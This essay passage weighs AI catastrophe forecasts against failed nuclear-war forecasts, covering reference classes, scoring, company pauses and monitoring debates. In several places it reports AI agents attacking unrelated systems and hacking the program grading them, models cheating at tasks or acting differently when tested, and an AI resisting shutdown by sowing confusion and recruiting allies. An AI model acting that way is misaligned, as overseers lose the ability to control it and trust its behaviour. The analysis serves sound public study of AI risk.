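Sceptics can use the nuclear forecasts to challenge a pattern of reasoning, which is a better argument than saying that people have been wrong before. Bertrand Russell, who saw world government as the only alternative to catastrophe, reasoned much as Soares does, and so did Snow and Jonathan Schell. They thought that the current situation could not last, that it could end badly in many ways, and that only a drastic change would prevent this. All three underrated the chance that rivals would get by with partial measures, which is what happened. If this reasoning failed for nuclear war, that is a reason to distrust it for AI, where nobody can check it yet.

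The argument can be given rough numbers. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that forecasters who reason this way are right 90% of the time, as they believe, or only 20% of the time. Before seeing any results, the reader should give their next forecast 55%. One failure is eight times as likely if they are usually wrong, so it lowers the 55% to 28%. A second, independent failure lowers it to 21%. (The Cold War forecasts were only partly independent, so a second failure among them counts for less than this.)

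This seriously weakens the case for an estimate of 90%. But further failures can't lower the estimate below 20%, because that is how often the reader thought the unreliable forecasters would be right. The failures show that these forecasters were overconfident, but they don't show how small the danger is. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% has almost no reason to lower that estimate, since moderate forecasts such as the RAND panel's did not fail.

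Scott Alexander, who writes often about AI risk, has replied to a cruder version that he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which is that people once worried about coffee and it turned out fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander answers that one false alarm refutes only the claim that every alarm is right. People have also taken some dangers too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the growing tension before the First World War. To draw a general rule from such examples, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that perhaps nobody could. An example is also almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for it. Even the coffee example is doubtful, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolutions, and coffee houses did help to bring revolutions about.

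He admits that people worried about AI argue the same way. They like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one.

Alexander's reply defeats the argument from coffee but only weakens the one from nuclear war. Snow's forecast is relevant because it resembles Soares's in structure as well as in pessimism. However, sceptics collected these forecasts because they failed. The observation selection effect applies here too, since no one would have survived to add a correct forecast of extinction to the list.

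### Is there anything to compare AI with?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no past record can supply a probability of existential catastrophe from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They also see no reliable theory from which to calculate the probability, so they regard such estimates as guesses.

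Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A good track record can't correct for this bias. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic scoring and about a trillion with Brier scoring.

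That is a strong point about whether a risk is 1% or one in a million. It has no bearing on whether a risk is 90% or 10%, because a handful of forecasts is enough to show that someone regularly confuses the two. If AI has no reference class, then failed forecasts of nuclear war can't be part of one. A reader who accepts this part of their case has to give up both the high estimates and the argument from failed forecasts.

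Freitas Groff (2023) tried several reference classes anyway. The starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them. Most of the classes did not support odds of doom above one half. The chance of AGI controlling the resources people now control was much higher, between 5% and 60%. These ranges exclude both Soares's 90% and a confident zero. But the choice of class makes the extinction estimate vary by a factor of more than 1,600, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

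It may be more useful to ask why the earlier disasters did or did not happen, and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### What the people in charge want

John Mueller argues that the nuclear peace has held mainly because no leader wanted a war. The people building AI do not want to lose control of it either. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress that September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

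But leaders could avoid nuclear war by not launching weapons, and nobody made money from a launch. AI companies make money by building more capable systems, so their ordinary business brings them closer to the danger. Mueller's argument was also weakest on accidents, and an AI takeover would be an accident for humans, even though the AI intended it.

Whether AI systems have any such aim is disputed. In July, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current models may cheat at a task or break common-sense rules to finish it, but do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing something else. He concludes that developers can still trust one model to watch another. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm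 of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Seeking a better grade fits Barak's description. But the targets had nothing to do with the task, and the agents worked together, while Barak's monitoring scheme depends on models not doing so.

### One remedy or several

The millennium bug was manageable partly because one kind of repair blocked thousands of routes to failure. Whether one solution could do the same for AI depends on which disasters are counted. All of Soares's routes lead to misaligned AI, and he concedes that a good enough technical solution might make good management or worldwide cooperation unnecessary. More time would help with nearly every condition for avoiding disaster.

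Barak's wider list includes terrorists using AI to make weapons, AI escaping control, a small group using AI to seize power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. He adds a "hot mess", in which many lesser troubles combine, and thinks this is the most likely form of disaster. Keeping the best models away from the public would make weapons harder to build, but it would also give more power to whoever still had access. Barak gives no probabilities, but if the five routes were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 41%. A policy that halved two of those probabilities and doubled a third would barely change the total.

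Barak thinks some measures help against almost every route, especially better technical safety, which would make AI more trustworthy in government and less likely to escape. Despite listing many routes, he thinks things will probably turn out well, so a long list evidently doesn't force anyone to a high total probability of catastrophe.

### Warnings and second chances

The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers into setting up a hotline, and most of the nuclear wars that forecasters had in mind would have left survivors who could learn from them. Yudkowsky thinks people will have no such chance to learn with AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that they could solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worries that they have to succeed on the first critical try.

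Everything before that try can still serve as a warning, as the swarm incident did. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei urged every company to act as if it had happened to them, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that those evaluators have started work and that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This hotline is following much milder trouble than the one of 1963, which came after the most dangerous week of the Cold War, as someone who believes in sleepwalk bias would expect.

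The incident is no more reassuring than NASA's eroded seals were to Richard Feynman. According to Amodei, the damage stayed small because the agents had limited ability, and a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Developers also noticed the problem after it happened, and by the rule that Doomimir's reader proposed, they are therefore less likely to prevent the next one.

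Future warnings about AI may be harder to interpret than past warnings about nuclear war. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that if a government tried to shut down a dangerous system, the public might not know whether the AI was at fault or whether officials or companies were abusing it, and the AI could recruit human allies. He added that models can already detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Soviet missiles could not change their behaviour during inspections.

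Barak expects that developers who monitor models throughout training, and not just at the end, will see signs of scheming before it becomes dangerous. He and Christiano agree that monitoring could fail, and differ mainly on how likely that is.

### How many have to hold back

For most of the Cold War, avoiding nuclear war depended on two governments, and later on about nine. If each government independently has a 95% chance of not starting a nuclear war over some period, the chance that none of them starts one is about 90% with two governments and 63% with nine.

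Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, so few have to hold back. But a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The number who must hold back could also rise suddenly, because AI algorithms are easier to steal than warheads ever were. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano says that unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms.

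An agreement could make everyone hold back together, acting as a common cause in humanity's favour. The nuclear powers partly achieved this with the 1963 test ban and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barak warns that a pause in AI would be harder to verify, because a company might disguise training a new model as running an old one. A pause might also lock in the lead of the companies now ahead, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the countries that had already tested a bomb.

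The first American agreement is much weaker than a treaty. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

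Anthropic then went further on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable, and Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

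Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates of what these steps achieve from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

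The six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they use the same model, so their results are not independent support. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

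These criticisms are only about the delay. The six weeks were also meant to make the model harder to steal, and if they do, fewer people will have to hold back later. Still, a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts only if people do enough in response, and so far they have done much less about AI than they did about the millennium bug.

AI partly resembles nuclear weapons in the motives involved, though commercial pressure makes restraint harder. It looks worse on second chances and on what people give up by holding back. These differences are reasons not to assume that because nuclear war has been avoided, an AI catastrophe will be too. But they don't justify returning to the 90% estimate, because none of them shows that people will fail at nearly everything they try.

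### Which forecasts can be scored

Christiano's forecasts are easier to test than Soares's. He opened his lectures by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth and people cannot stop them. He puts the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of *superintelligence*, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down.

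Christiano's 50% chance over three years, spread evenly, is a risk of 21% a year, not far below the 26% implied by Snow's forecast. Unlike Snow, he leaves an even chance of being wrong. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms until their security is better. Like Russell at his rally, he is trying to persuade an audience, but he can point to recent events, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

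The last column of the table shows how strongly a non-event would favour a sceptic who had given the outcome almost no chance.

| Forecast | Stated chance | When it can be scored | Odds for the sceptic if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: superintelligence, if nobody slows down | about 1 in 3 | November 2027 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Christiano: AI takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 | about 1.1 to 1 |
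| Christiano: AI takeover within three years, at full speed | about 50% | November 2029 | 2 to 1 |
| Amodei: agents able to take over the internet | none given | March to September 2027 | cannot be calculated |
| Soares: ruin in our lifetimes | over 90% | no fixed date | cannot be calculated yet |
| Barak: AI turns out well | over 50% | no fixed date | does not apply |

We will probably learn the most from the forecast of superintelligence. If it comes true, the result will favour Christiano by about 17 to 1 over someone who gave it 2%, and people may still be alive to score it. Two of his forecasts are conditional on nobody slowing down, the kind of condition that made Snow's and Herman Kahn's forecasts so hard to score. The condition still holds, since a delay of two or three days hardly counts as slowing down, but it would no longer hold under a strict international agreement.

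Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a claim about what agents could do, so he may still have been right even if no such attack happens by September 2027. Only tests of the agents could settle it. Soares's estimate would take a long time to test even if it had a date, because he expects the danger to arrive with AGI. Years without a catastrophe before then are very weak evidence against his estimate.

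The AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days can't be scored, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not delayed. But outsiders can check whether the company waits until January to begin pretraining, and its embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps to the 14 days.
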